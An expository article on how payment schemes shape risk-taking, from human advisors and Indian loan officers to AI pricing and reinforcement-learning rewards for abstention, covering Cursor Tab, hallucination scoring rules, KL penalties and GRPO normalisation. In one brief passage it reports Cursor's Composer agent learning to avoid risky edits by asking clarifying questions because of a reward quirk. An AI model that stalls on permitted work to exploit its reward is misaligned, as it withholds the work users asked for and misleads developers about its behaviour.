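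When effort matters, a bonus may be the better contract. In *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, Palomino and Prat (2002) studied a manager who privately chooses how hard to work and how much risk to take, and whose pay cannot fall below zero. They found that, under general conditions, the investor's best contract pays a fixed sum whenever the return exceeds a threshold. In their model, the manager can also secretly destroy part of the return, which rules out any contract that pays more for a worse result.

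This contract usually fails to produce the right amount of risk, because the investor also uses the threshold to avoid overpaying the manager. A higher threshold makes the manager take more risk. Palomino and Prat worked out the direction of the error when effort makes only a small difference. If moving away from the ideal level of risk sharply reduces the expected return, the investor sets a high threshold and the manager takes too much risk. If moving away hardly reduces the return, the manager takes too little.

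### Limits on failure pay

Most organisations would find it hard to explain why they paid someone after a visible failure. Lukyanov and colleagues suggest less conspicuous forms of payment, such as a guarantee that the advisor will keep the job, or an appraisal based on whether the recommendation was reasonable at the time. They also consider a cap on failure pay. The cheapest contract then pays up to the cap after a failure and provides any remaining incentive through a success bonus. In the hospital example, a cap of 0.4 requires a bonus of 0.6, and the total cost is 275, compared with 125 without a cap and 375 with a bonus alone.

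Even without a cap, an organisation should not remove all of the advisor's excess caution. Suppose a hospital gains 10 from each success and loses 10 from each failure, so its ideal cutoff is 0.5. If it accepts a cutoff of 0.51, it loses ten risky recommendations, which would have brought it only 1 in total because they were almost as likely to fail as to succeed. But it saves nearly 10 in failure protection, since it can pay a little less after every failure. Lukyanov and colleagues prove that full correction is never optimal, because the recommendations lost by moving slightly above the ideal cutoff are always worth almost nothing, and the savings are larger.

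With S and F held fixed, the hospital's best cutoff is about 0.54 if it can pay for failures, and its advisor would recommend the new treatment to 46% of patients. If it can pay only for successes, the best cutoff is about 0.60 and the advisor would recommend the treatment to 40%. Without any payment, the advisor would recommend it to 33%. A hospital may therefore be too cautious because a rule stops it from paying for failures. In Lukyanov and colleagues' illustration, where S and F adjust to the cutoff, the best rate of risky recommendations to pay for is 48.5%, between the 45% that occurs without payment and the ideal 50%.

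Review before implementation can replace some of this payment. Lukyanov and colleagues add a reviewer who detects and stops a certain share of the bad projects. If outsiders learn of a veto, it harms the advisor's reputation as much as a failure would. A secret veto does less harm because outsiders cannot tell it from safe advice. Either way, the advisor avoids any personal loss that the project's failure would have caused. In the illustration, the advisor needs no further encouragement once the reviewer catches about 7% of bad projects openly, or about 5% secretly. If the reviewer caught more than that, the organisation would have to restrain the advisor.

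### Paying for an AI's results

The argument about cost doesn't apply to training, because awarding 375 points of reward costs a developer no more than awarding 125. Failure protection would also have no loss to offset unless the developer penalized failed recommendations. Without that penalty, if a model received reward only after failures, every risky recommendation would raise its expected reward, and the least promising ones would raise it most.

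Cost matters again when a customer buys advice from a company that runs an AI system. Most such companies charge by the amount of text processed or by subscription. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) argues that charging by the amount of text can encourage wordy answers, while subscriptions can encourage answers that are cheap to produce. It notes that several prominent providers now promote prices based on outcomes. For recruitment, such a contract might set one price for each candidate successfully screened and another for each successful hire.

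One current example is Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions for businesses. According to the supplier's pricing page, *Get the #1 AI Agent*, a business pays $0.99 for each resolved conversation and nothing when Fin simply passes a conversation to the staff. The page lists no charge to the supplier for a wrong answer. In the formula, s is 0.99 while f and u are zero, so the cutoff is zero and the supplier gains by having Fin attempt every question. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer asks for no further help after Fin's last answer, which, taken literally, includes customers who give up.

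Fin also sorts sales prospects, at $9.99 for each one that meets the business's criteria and $0.99 for each one that doesn't. The price doesn't depend on whether the prospect later buys anything, so the supplier earns $9 more by accepting a doubtful prospect than by rejecting it. The only protection against this in the price list is that the business writes the criteria.

In practice, wrong answers also hurt the supplier's reputation. If each one cost it a dollar in lost future business, the cutoff would be about 0.5, and the supplier would resemble the economists' human advisor. A customer who found the supplier too cautious could then offer a higher price per resolution or, more cheaply, commit to not cancelling after a few failures. However, these incentives would affect the company, which would still have to retrain the model or change its instructions.

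A customer who finds the supplier too bold needs a different contract. Leaving reputation aside, a cutoff of 0.6 would require either a charge of about $1.49 for each wrong answer or a fee of about 59 cents for each conversation the AI passes on. With 1,000 questions and evenly spread success probabilities, the customer would pay about $198 with the charge or $673 with the fee. At the current price, the supplier would earn $495 by attempting every question, so it would probably ask for a higher price per resolution before accepting the charge.

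*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) estimates how much difference such liability could make. It compares a contract that bills for the amount of text processed with one that pays for correct work and makes the provider liable for damage from wrong work. In its scenario, switching to the second contract cuts correct deliveries from 38.3 to 19.4 and wrong ones from 61.3 to 2.9, so the share that are correct rises from 38% to 87%. The customer moves from a large loss to a small profit, and the provider also earns more. These figures are calculated, not taken from a contract in use, and they assume that an inspection can accurately estimate the probability that each piece of work is correct. Under some other assumptions about the value of the work, the customer still loses money.

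### Does a bonus produce honest advice?

A principal may get the desired risk rate and still receive bad advice in individual cases. Suppose that for some patients a success is worth 30 to the hospital instead of 10, while a failure still costs 10. The hospital would want those patients to have the new treatment whenever p is above 0.25. An advisor with a fixed bonus and a cutoff of 0.5 would still recommend the standard treatment for them when p is between 0.25 and 0.5. If the advisor instead received 10% of the hospital's gains and bore 10% of its losses, and had no other interests, its cutoff would be 0.25 for these patients and 0.5 for the others.

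Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in *Decision Scoring Rules* that a share of this kind is essentially the only payment that works in general. In their model, a principal asks an expert which action to take and what will probably happen. The principal follows the recommendation and pays the expert according to the prediction and the outcome. Nobody observes what another action would have led to. Apart from degenerate cases, honesty is the expert's best policy, whatever the expert believes, only if the payment rises linearly with the principal's gain or does not depend on it at all. Only a payment that rises with the gain gives the expert a positive reason to recommend the best action.

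Suppose two actions are equally good for the principal but one pays the expert more. The expert would still prefer the better-paid action if it were slightly worse for the principal. Expected pay can therefore depend on the choice of action only through the principal's expected gain.

Paying for accurate predictions violates this condition. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, gives an honest forecaster an expected score of 1 for a certain outcome and 0.5 for an even chance. An expert whose pay depended on this score would rather recommend a treatment that is sure to fail than one that works half the time, since the failure is easier to predict.

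The principal can still learn something about the expert's beliefs by selling shares at rising prices. The expert buys until the next share costs more than the gain they expect from it, so the number bought reveals that expected gain. In a simple version, the expert states the expected gain and is paid that number times the actual gain, minus half the number's square. If a success gains 10, a failure loses 10 and p is 80%, the true expected gain is 6. Stating 6 earns the expert 18 on average, while stating 4 or 8 earns 16. An honest expert also earns more when the expected gain is larger, so they still have an incentive to recommend the best action. But the rule cannot give a strict incentive to reveal anything else about the recommended action, such as how widely its possible results vary.

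A success bonus combined with career concerns can work like a share of the hospital's gains and losses. With S = 1, F = 2 and a bonus of 1, the advisor gains 2 from a success and loses 2 from a failure, which is 20% of the hospital's own gain or loss of 10. Failure protection of 1 instead of the bonus leaves the advisor with 10%. Neither payment matches a share any longer if the advisor's reputation changes or a patient has more to gain than usual. The bonus also doesn't depend on the probability the advisor states, so it gives the advisor no reason to state p honestly.

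An advisor without career concerns would have to bear real losses to hold a share. If it can't, the principal can add a fixed payment to every case, large enough to cover the worst result. Suppose a success is worth 10 and a failure -10 to each of the two hospitals with a cutoff of 0.5. The hospital that charges for failures has then given the advisor a 10% share. The other has given the same share plus 1 per patient, so it pays 1,250 instead of 250.

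Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the result to several experts. None of them may profit when the principal's project fails, unless the other experts' information already settles part of the question. For a company, this means that no advisor may bet against its shares. Failure protection meets this condition only if the harm to reputation still leaves the advisor worse off after a failure than after a success.

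Two proposals get around the theorem. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), whose work Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss, have the principal choose at random, giving every action some chance, and put more weight on the scores of actions that were less likely to be chosen. Experts then have an incentive to predict honestly for every action, but the principal must sometimes take one that looks inferior. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has several experts compete, so that one's gain is another's loss, and the principal acts on the most favourable prediction.

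The bonus may also come from a company selling a product rather than from the customer who needs the advice. In *When Liability is Not Enough* by Honda, Inderst and Ottaviani (2022), two companies sell through the same advisor and can pay a bonus for a second sale. After selling one company's product to the first customer, the advisor lowers the standard for recommending it to the next. Suppose the advisor values a suitable recommendation 1 more than an unsuitable one. A bonus of 0.2 lowers the required probability of a good match from 50% to 40%. If a regulator doubles the advisor's liability for bad advice, a bonus of 0.4 brings the required probability back to 40%. Honda and colleagues found that companies would raise the bonus in response, so the bias would stay the same.

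### Evidence from loan officers

Loan officers face much the same choice as the advisor in the theory. Approving an application is risky because everyone can later see whether the borrower repaid, while nobody learns what a rejected applicant would have done. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper ran an experiment with 206 loan officers from Indian commercial banks. The officers judged real applications for small business loans that a bank had already processed, so the researchers could pay the officers based on the actual outcomes. Each session included four applications from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had defaulted and one that the bank had rejected. The officers did not know these proportions.

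The researchers assigned payment schemes at random. None of the three main schemes was a pure success bonus, but the general formula gives a prediction for each.

| | Baseline | Reward and penalty | Payment for volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rupees if an approved loan performs | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Rupees if an approved loan defaults | 0 | −100 | 20 |
| Rupees for rejecting an application | 10 | 0 | 0 |
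| Predicted cutoff | 50% | 67% | Approve everything |
| Applications approved | 72% | 69% | 84% |
| Good borrowers approved | 78% | 75% | 87% |
| Defaulters rejected | 28% | 39% | 19% |

Approval rates moved in the predicted direction, but only a little. Officers who earned money for every approval still turned down 16% of applications, which Cole and colleagues attribute to career concerns or other reputational motives. The penalty lowered the approval rate by only three percentage points, perhaps because few applicants fell between the two cutoffs. Officers also couldn't lose more than they had earned in a session. This limit weakened the penalty, but removing it in some sessions made little difference.

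The penalty had a clearer effect on quality. Officers rejected 11 percentage points more of the defaulters but only three points more of the good borrowers, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just stricter. They also worked harder. When each additional section of an application cost three rupees to read, officers who faced the penalty bought about one more section per application than those on the baseline scheme. The gap between the payments for a good and a bad loan (s + f in the formula) was 150 rupees under the penalty scheme and 20 under the baseline. Profit per approved loan rose by $149 to $176, about 3% of the typical loan. The improvement in detecting defaulters is less certain, because it shrinks to six points and is no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusts for differences between individual officers and loans.

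Delaying payment weakened the incentive. When officers had to wait three months for their earnings, those who faced the penalty no longer bought extra information. An employer who pays for loan performance always has to wait for some of the results, so such pay may have a smaller effect in a bank than in the immediate-payment sessions.

Pay may also have affected the officers' stated judgements. Officers paid for volume gave applications slightly better risk ratings, by about 0.15 standard deviations, although the ratings had no effect on their pay. This difference disappears when the analysis adjusts for individual officers and loans, so it is weak evidence that a payment can distort p as well as the cutoff.

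Paying for volume did more damage in a real bank. Agarwal and Ben-David (2018), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a controlled experiment where a bank paid some of its loan officers for the amount they lent. The number of new loans rose by 31% and their average size by 15%, while the default rate rose by 24%. Some of the growth came from extra applicants the officers attracted, so the growth does not measure the change in their cutoff alone.

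The bank could not have detected the decline in quality from its files, since the approved borrowers looked the same as before on paper. Agarwal and Ben-David found that officers had given more weight to hard information, such as figures in the application, and overlooked unfavourable impressions that were harder to record. The bank's statistical model also stopped predicting defaults, presumably because it had depended on officers turning away people who looked sound on paper but not in person.

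Neither study varied a success bonus over enough levels to test the one-to-one mapping, and neither offered failure protection. The closest evidence on failure protection comes from a laboratory experiment by Ederer and Manso (2013), in which participants ran a simulated lemonade stand over many rounds. People paid a share of profits only from the later rounds lost no pay by failing early. They explored more, and were more likely to discover a better strategy, than people paid a fixed wage or a share of all profits. The threat of dismissal discouraged exploration, and a severance payment reduced this effect. These results support protecting people from the consequences of failure, but the participants could use each failure to improve their next attempt, which an advisor making a single recommendation cannot do.

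## What does the same payment do to a model trained by reinforcement learning?

The loan officers responded only weakly to their pay, perhaps because they also cared about their careers. A trained model has no career, so its reward should determine its policy. To work out that policy, we assume for now that the developer learns whether each risky recommendation succeeded, and that training finds the policy with the highest expected reward.

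### When to show a code suggestion

Cursor is a code editor with a model called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next change. The editor can show the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Showing a suggestion is the risky action because a wrong one is distracting, and showing nothing is the safe action.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trained Tab to make this choice. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, showing the suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is p − 0.25. The best policy therefore shows a suggestion when acceptance is at least 25% likely. The general formula gives the same cutoff, with s = 0.75, f = 0.25 and u = 0. Acceptance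 stands in for success here, although programmers sometimes accept faulty code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If programmers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70. A higher cutoff alone could not have kept the number of accepted suggestions the same, since it would also have removed some that programmers would have accepted. If the two versions handled similar requests, the new model must also have become better at writing suggestions or at judging which ones to show.

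Jackson and colleagues describe the result as a policy that "targets a particular accept rate", but their reward sets a cutoff, which is the lowest acceptance probability at which a suggestion is worth showing. The accept rate is an average over all the suggestions above that cutoff, so it can differ between programmers who have the same model and the same cutoff. If one programmer's requests have acceptance probabilities p spread evenly between 0 and 1, Tab makes suggestions for 75% of them, and the programmer accepts 63% of these. If another programmer's work is less predictable, with G(p) = √p, Tab makes suggestions for only 50% of requests, and the accept rate is 58%.

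Cursor's actual reward also took into account the length of a suggestion and the chance to jump to another place in the code and suggest more there. With such a reward, the cutoff can differ between suggestions. For example, if the reward for an accepted suggestion were doubled for a long one and the penalty for rejection stayed the same, the long suggestion would be worth showing at any p above 14%.

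A developer can also start by setting how often the model makes predictions. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2*, a post about a rival editor's model, points out that anyone can raise the accept rate by requiring more confidence, so that the model predicts less often. Cognition decided to hold the frequency of predictions constant and judge the model by how much code it helped people write. Some testers still found the model too aggressive while others found it not bold enough, so Cognition let users choose the level of aggressiveness.

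Turning an overall target into a reward for single cases requires some knowledge of the cases. In *Introducing SWE-Check*, Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained a bug-reporting model to raise a score that combines precision, the share of reported bugs that are real, with recall, the share of real bugs that the model reports. The score favors precision because early versions of the model raised too many false alarms. Yet the reward they derived for each case was half the precision plus the recall. By the formula for their score, these weights are right only when recall is about 35% of precision. If the two had been equal at the start, precision would have needed four times the weight of recall. They kept the weights fixed because the right ones changed little during training, but they suggest recalculating them if the model's precision and recall move too far.

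### Why the data must be fresh

Cursor uses a policy gradient method, in which the model chooses partly at random and each update favours the choices that earned more reward. The method estimates the right change only if the data come from the current policy. Suppose the old policy showed a certain kind of bad suggestion in 90% of cases, and the new one shows it in 10%. The old data then contain nine times as many of these suggestions as the new policy would produce, so an update based on that data would lower their probability nine times too strongly.

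Cursor therefore has to release each new version to its users before it can take the next training step. Jackson and colleagues report that releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, which makes such short cycles possible.

The company later used the method on Composer, its coding agent, with a cycle of about five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that part of the reward came from Composer's edits, so asking the user a question instead carried no penalty. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking for clarification. Because of a quirk in the reward, this never stopped being worthwhile, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling if the company hadn't changed the reward. The cutoff in the general formula depends on the safe action's payoff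 u as well as on s and f, so a developer has to check what reward the model gets for avoiding the risk.

### The same rule for answering questions

A similar reward can teach a model when to answer a question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposed a scoring rule for any cutoff t. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). With s = 1, f = t/(1 − t) and u = 0, the general formula gives c = t.

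The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a cutoff of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% cutoff, but its formula gives 3.) Most tests of language models have no penalty, which is equivalent to a cutoff of zero, so a model that maximises its score on them should always guess. Cursor's simplified reward is the same rule with a cutoff of 25% and all rewards and penalties multiplied by 0.75.

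The cutoff is much older. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trace it to a 1970 paper by Chow on recognition systems that can reject an input. Kalai and colleagues proposed their version for testing models, but other researchers use such payments as training rewards. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, suggest a penalty of 1 for wrong answers in homework help and 100 in medical diagnosis. The best policy would then be to answer a homework question when p is above 50% and a medical one only when p is above 99%.

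Kalai and colleagues also want the penalty or the cutoff included in each question. If the cutoff varies but isn't in the question, no single model can do best at every cutoff unless it is always right. If the cutoff is in the question, the ideal policy compares p with the user's chosen cutoff. One model could then serve both the student and the doctor without the developer retraining it for each.

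Under these ideal conditions, the rule guarantees a hit rate above t, because the model answers only questions with a p above t. How often the model answers still depends on the mix of questions.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Without a KL penalty, the best policy always recommends risk above the cutoff and never below it. Adding the penalty changes this by keeping the policy closer to the starting model.

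Let π₀ be the probability that the starting model recommends risk in a certain case, and π the probability after training. If safe advice earns nothing, recommending risk earns V = ps − (1 − p)f on average. With a penalty of strength β, training maximises

πV − β[π log(π/π₀) + (1 − π) log((1 − π)/(1 − π₀))]

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence for a choice between two options. A small increase in π adds V to the reward for each unit of probability, and adds β times the change in log-odds to the penalty. Log-odds are the logarithm of π/(1 − π), which is 0 at a probability of 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and −2.2 at 10%. At the best π the gain equals the cost, so

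log(π/(1 − π)) = log(π₀/(1 − π₀)) + (ps − (1 − p)f)/β

Che and colleagues derive the same result for a model that can adjust its probability of answering separately for each question. The general version, for any number of options, multiplies each option's starting probability by e^(expected reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Physicists call this the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts that Todorov and Kappen found related results in control theory in the 2000s, and that researchers on language models largely rediscovered them.

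A language model writes text rather than picking from a list of two options, and many texts could recommend the new treatment. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (Song and Zhu, 2026) shows that the formula still holds for the total probability of all texts that make the same choice, provided that they earn the same reward. The best policy changes only these totals, not the relative probabilities of texts that make the same choice.

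Suppose a hospital has three equally common groups of patients, for whom the new treatment succeeds with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The starting model recommends it to half of each group. The reward is 2 for a success and −1 for a failure, so the cutoff without a KL penalty is 1/3. The expected rewards for recommending the treatment are −0.4, 0.5 and 1.4.

| Success probability | Recommended without a penalty | With β = 0.1 | With β = 1 |
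|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 2% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 99% | 62% |
| 0.8 | 100% | Nearly 100% | 80% |
| All patients (q) | 67% | 67% | 61% |

The weak penalty hardly changes the policy. With the strong penalty, the model still recommends the new treatment to 40% of the patients who are least likely to benefit. The risk rate falls by only six percentage points, to 61%, but the hit rate falls from 65% to 57%. A cutoff policy that reached the same risk rate by not recommending the treatment to some of the middle group would have a hit rate of 66%. Two policies can therefore have the same risk rate and give advice of very different quality.

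### One reward for each rate

With a KL penalty, the risk rate q rises smoothly as the success reward s increases. In each case, the derivative of π with respect to s is pπ(1 − π)/β, which is positive if success is possible and the starting model sometimes makes each recommendation. Since q is the average of π over all cases, it rises too, and no two values of s produce the same risk rate. Without career concerns, s is the bonus b. The one-to-one mapping therefore holds for a trained policy, as long as β, f, the starting model and the mix of cases stay the same.

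A human advisor could have several risk rates for the same bonus because the harm from a failure depended on public expectations. The model's reward doesn't depend on what anyone expects of it, so each bonus has only one best policy.

The bonus needed for a given rate still depends on β. In the hospital example, a 40% rate requires a success reward of 0.75 when β is 0.1 but only 0.17 when β is 1. An 80% rate requires 3.8 when β is 0.1 and 4.9 when β is 1. The stronger penalty at β = 1 keeps the rate closer to the starting model's 50%, so the developer needs less reward for a lower target and more for a higher one.

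The starting model matters most when the penalty is strong. Suppose again that a success earns 2 and a failure loses 1. With β = 1, starting models that recommend the new treatment to 10%, 50% or 90% of each group have risk rates of 18%, 61% and 92% after training. With β = 0.1, the rates are 65%, 67% and 71%. A developer who keeps the same reward but changes the starting model may therefore get a very different risk rate.

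Che and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.001 and 0.05, for rewards on roughly this scale. At 0.01, the ideal policy is close to a sharp cutoff. If the starting model recommends risk half the time, the probability of recommending risk rises from 10% to 90% as p increases by 1.5 percentage points. An extreme starting model can still shift the cutoff. If it recommends risk 99.9% of the time and β is 0.05, the trained model recommends risk more than half the time once p exceeds about 22%, instead of 33%. A starting model that never gave safe advice could not learn to give it, because training cannot raise a probability of zero.

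Developers can also weaken the penalty without changing β. Some train in several rounds and measure the penalty in each round from the model the previous round produced. Song and Zhu show that, if every round finds the best policy, ten rounds with β = 1 give the same result as one round with β = 0.1. In the hospital example, the risk rate would rise from 50% to 61% after the first round and to 67% after the tenth.

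Song and Zhu also tested the general formula on a model that chose which safety test or physics check to run next. Each choice earned a fixed reward. The predicted changes correlated with the measured changes at 0.76 for the safety tests and 0.89 for the physics checks. But Song and Zhu first had to fit β to the data, and the model behaved as if the penalty were three to three and a half times as strong as the nominal one. They attribute this to training that stopped before the model reached the best policy. With much stronger penalties, the fitted and nominal values were nearly equal.

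### Low targets and negative bonuses

A developer can make the reward for a success negative, which a human advisor's principal cannot do, but using a negative reward to reach a low recommendation rate is a mistake. In the hospital example with β = 1, the model recommends the new treatment 38% of the time when the reward for a success, s, is 0. Lowering that rate to 20% by changing only s would require s = −1.8. The model would then get less reward for a success than for a failure, so it would recommend the new treatment to 24% of the patients with the lowest chance of success and 16% of those with the highest.

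The developer should increase the penalty for failure instead. If a success still earns 2, a failure penalty of about 7.4 also lowers the rate to 20%. The model then recommends the treatment to 53% of the patients with the highest chance of success and to fewer than 1% of those with the lowest. Either approach allows a single setting for the risk rate, but only the failure penalty lowers the rate by making the model more selective.

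### Steps in the rate

Without a KL penalty, the three groups of patients cause the same problem as the lab test with three possible results. If the reward is s for a success and −1 for a failure, the model recommends the new treatment to nobody when s is below 0.25, to one third of patients when s is between 0.25 and 1, to two thirds when s is between 1 and 4, and to everyone when s is above 4.

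A developer who wants a rate of 50% has to set s at exactly 1 and have the model recommend the treatment to half of the middle group. At that reward, risky and safe advice are equally good for these patients, so the reward does not favor half over any other share. The developer could instead train two models, one with a rate of one third and one with a rate of two thirds, and use each for half of the patients.

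The KL penalty determines the choice by favouring the starting model's probabilities. If s is 1 and the starting model is evenly balanced, the trained model recommends the treatment to exactly half of the middle group for any β above zero. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a similar effect in a model of training with noisy rewards. Without the penalty, training ends at one of two extremes. Any positive β gives a single stable balance between them, though a weak penalty can leave that balance very close to an extreme.

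Small values of β make the steps smooth but still very steep. With β = 0.01, the rate in the hospital example rises from 37% to 63% as s goes from about 0.96 to 1.04. Each value of s gives a different rate, but a small error in the reward could make the developer miss the target rate by a lot. The same would happen in question answering if a model either knew a fact, with p near 95%, or had only a vague idea, with p near 20%. Nearly every cutoff between those values would give the same answers.

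### The size of the reward

Multiplying every payment by the same positive number leaves the ideal cutoff unchanged, because the number cancels out of c = (u + f)/(s + f). With a KL penalty, this multiplication has the same effect as dividing β by that number. If the hospital's developer pays 20 for a success and charges 10 for a failure with β = 1, the risk rate is 67% instead of 61%, the same as if it paid 2 and charged 1 with β = 0.1. Adding the same amount to every payment still changes nothing.

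Two rewards with the same cutoff can therefore lead to different policies. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a second version of its scoring rule, in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns the cutoff t, which is 0.75 for a cutoff of 75%. In the original version, a correct answer also earns 1, but a wrong one loses 3 and abstaining earns 0, so the differences between the payments are four times as large. Suppose β is 0.1, the starting model answers half the time, and p is 85%. The best policy then answers with a probability of 73% under the second version and 98% under the original.

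The original penalty also grows very large at high cutoffs, reaching 99 when t is 99%. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) wanted a single model to follow any cutoff the user states. With such large penalties, questions with high cutoffs would have had too much influence on its training. One of their solutions multiplies every payment by 1 − t, so a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, as in Cursor's simplified reward. They prove that this does not change the ideal rule for answering, although the smaller payments also weaken the signal the model learns from.

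With these payments, s + f is always 1, so changing t moves the cutoff without changing how sharply the policy responds to p. A success bonus changes both the cutoff and the sharpness. If the hospital's developer raises s from 2 to 3 with β = 1, the cutoff without a KL penalty falls from 33% to 25%, and the risk rate with the penalty rises from 61% to 69%. If the developer instead sets s to 2.25 and f to 0.75, which keeps s + f at 3, the cutoff also falls to 25%, but the risk rate rises only to 66%.

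## Do trained models reach the rate the payment implies?

The calculations so far assumed that training finds the policy with the highest expected reward. In practice, training takes a limited number of steps and can end before finding that policy. A developer whose model abstains too often or too rarely therefore needs to know whether the training or the payment is at fault. Training has fallen short if another policy would have a higher expected reward under the same payment. If no other policy would, the payment itself favors the wrong rate of abstention.

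In the experiments below, researchers trained models and graded their answers against known solutions, so the reward did not depend on a reward model's estimate. Unless stated otherwise, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses f, which gives a cutoff of f/(1 + f).

### A separate model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues trained several copies of a language model, each with a different penalty. Models with 4 billion parameters solved competition mathematics problems, and models with 1.7 billion answered multiple-choice medical questions. Every prompt stated the penalty and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Before this training, stating a penalty hardly changed the medical model's behaviour.

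| Penalty f | Cutoff | Maths: abstained | Maths: wrong | Maths: hit rate | Medical: abstained | Medical: wrong | Medical: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% | 0.0% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% | 46.2% | 21.9% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% | 78.9% | 5.2% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% | 92.8% | 0.9% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 99.6% | Too few answers | Too few answers |

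A higher penalty always led to more abstention and fewer wrong answers, and every hit rate in the table is above its cutoff. Exceeding the cutoff proves little on mathematics, because the model without a penalty was already right 88.6% of the time.

Comparing neighbouring rows gives a stricter test. When the penalty rises from 1 to 2, the cutoff rises from 50% to 67%, so the ideal model stops answering questions with p in that range. On the medical questions, the share answered fell by 32.7 percentage points and the share answered correctly by 16.0 points. The dropped questions therefore had an average success rate of 49%. The same calculation for the other rows gives these results:

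| Change in penalty | Predicted p of the dropped questions | Maths | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0–50% | 14% | 39% |
| 1 to 2 | 50–67% | 90% | 49% |
| 2 to 5 | 67–83% | 83% | 69% |
| 5 to 10 | 83–91% | 88% | About 87% |

Six of the eight estimates are in the predicted range. The medical exception is about one point outside it, and the mathematical one is based on only about 50 of 2,538 problems. The estimates are rough, since separately trained models can differ in ability as well as caution. Also, between a tenth and a fifth of the mathematical answers that the automatic grader marked wrong were correct but written in notation it didn't accept. Even so, the payments seem to have moved the cutoff roughly as the formula predicts.

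The risk rate is much less certain. The medical model trained with a penalty of 1 answers 54% of questions and earns 0.100 per question under that penalty. The model trained with a penalty of 2 answers 21% and would earn 0.107 under a penalty of 1. The two earn almost the same because the questions that only the first model answers have a success rate close to the cutoff, where answering and abstaining are worth the same. When many questions are near the cutoff, different rates earn similar rewards, so training does little to favor one rate over another.

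The rate also changed with the questions. Mohamadi and colleagues tested the medical models on a second set of questions with much longer patient descriptions. Without a penalty, accuracy was similar on the two sets (50% and 53%), but the model trained with a penalty of 1 answered 54% of the first set and 76% of the second.

### Why one model ignored its target

Wu and co-authors tried to train a single model to follow any target cutoff, using a method called Explicit Risk Thresholding. They put a randomly chosen target t in each training prompt and applied the matching penalty, t/(1 − t). The model's error rate hardly changed with the target, which they attributed to noise from training on so many targets at once.

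He and colleagues reproduced the failure and traced it to the training algorithm. Explicit Risk Thresholding uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response.

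Suppose a group contains six correct answers and two wrong ones. With a target of 50%, the rewards are 1 and −1, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so the advantage is 0.58 for a correct answer and −1.73 for a wrong one. With a target of 90%, the reward for a wrong answer falls to −9, which lowers the average to −1.5 and raises the standard deviation to 4.33. The advantages are still 0.58 and −1.73.

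The same thing happens in any group with only two different rewards. Let d be the difference between them and h the share of responses that earn the higher one. The higher reward is (1 − h)d above the average, the lower one is hd below it, and the standard deviation is d√(h(1 − h)). The advantages are therefore

√((1 − h)/h) and −√(h/(1 − h))

The difference d has cancelled, and with it the size of the penalty.

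The penalty still matters in groups that contain all three outcomes. In a group with four correct answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions, the advantage of abstaining is −0.30 for a target of 50% and 0.42 for 90%. Training then discourages abstention at the low target and encourages it at the high one, as it should. But He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Eventually most groups had only one outcome, which makes every advantage zero. Doubling the group size from 8 to 16 didn't solve the problem.

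### Restoring the size of the penalty

He and colleagues propose RLEC, which subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation. In the group with six correct answers and two wrong ones, a wrong answer then has an advantage of −1.5 for a target of 50% and −7.5 for a target of 90%. To keep high targets from dominating training, RLEC also multiplies every payment by (1 − t)^k, where k rises gradually from 0 to 1. This phases in the rescaling by 1 − t from the previous section.

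Their tests with fixed values of k show why k has to change. With k at 0, the model soon learned to distinguish the targets, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With k at 0.5, it distinguished them only after about 400 training steps. With k at 1, it behaved almost the same at every target. The payments for a correct and a wrong answer then always differ by 1, so a group with only correct and wrong answers again contains no information about the target. A model that rarely abstains produces few other mixed groups. Restoring the division by the standard deviation in RLEC also made the targets indistinguishable.

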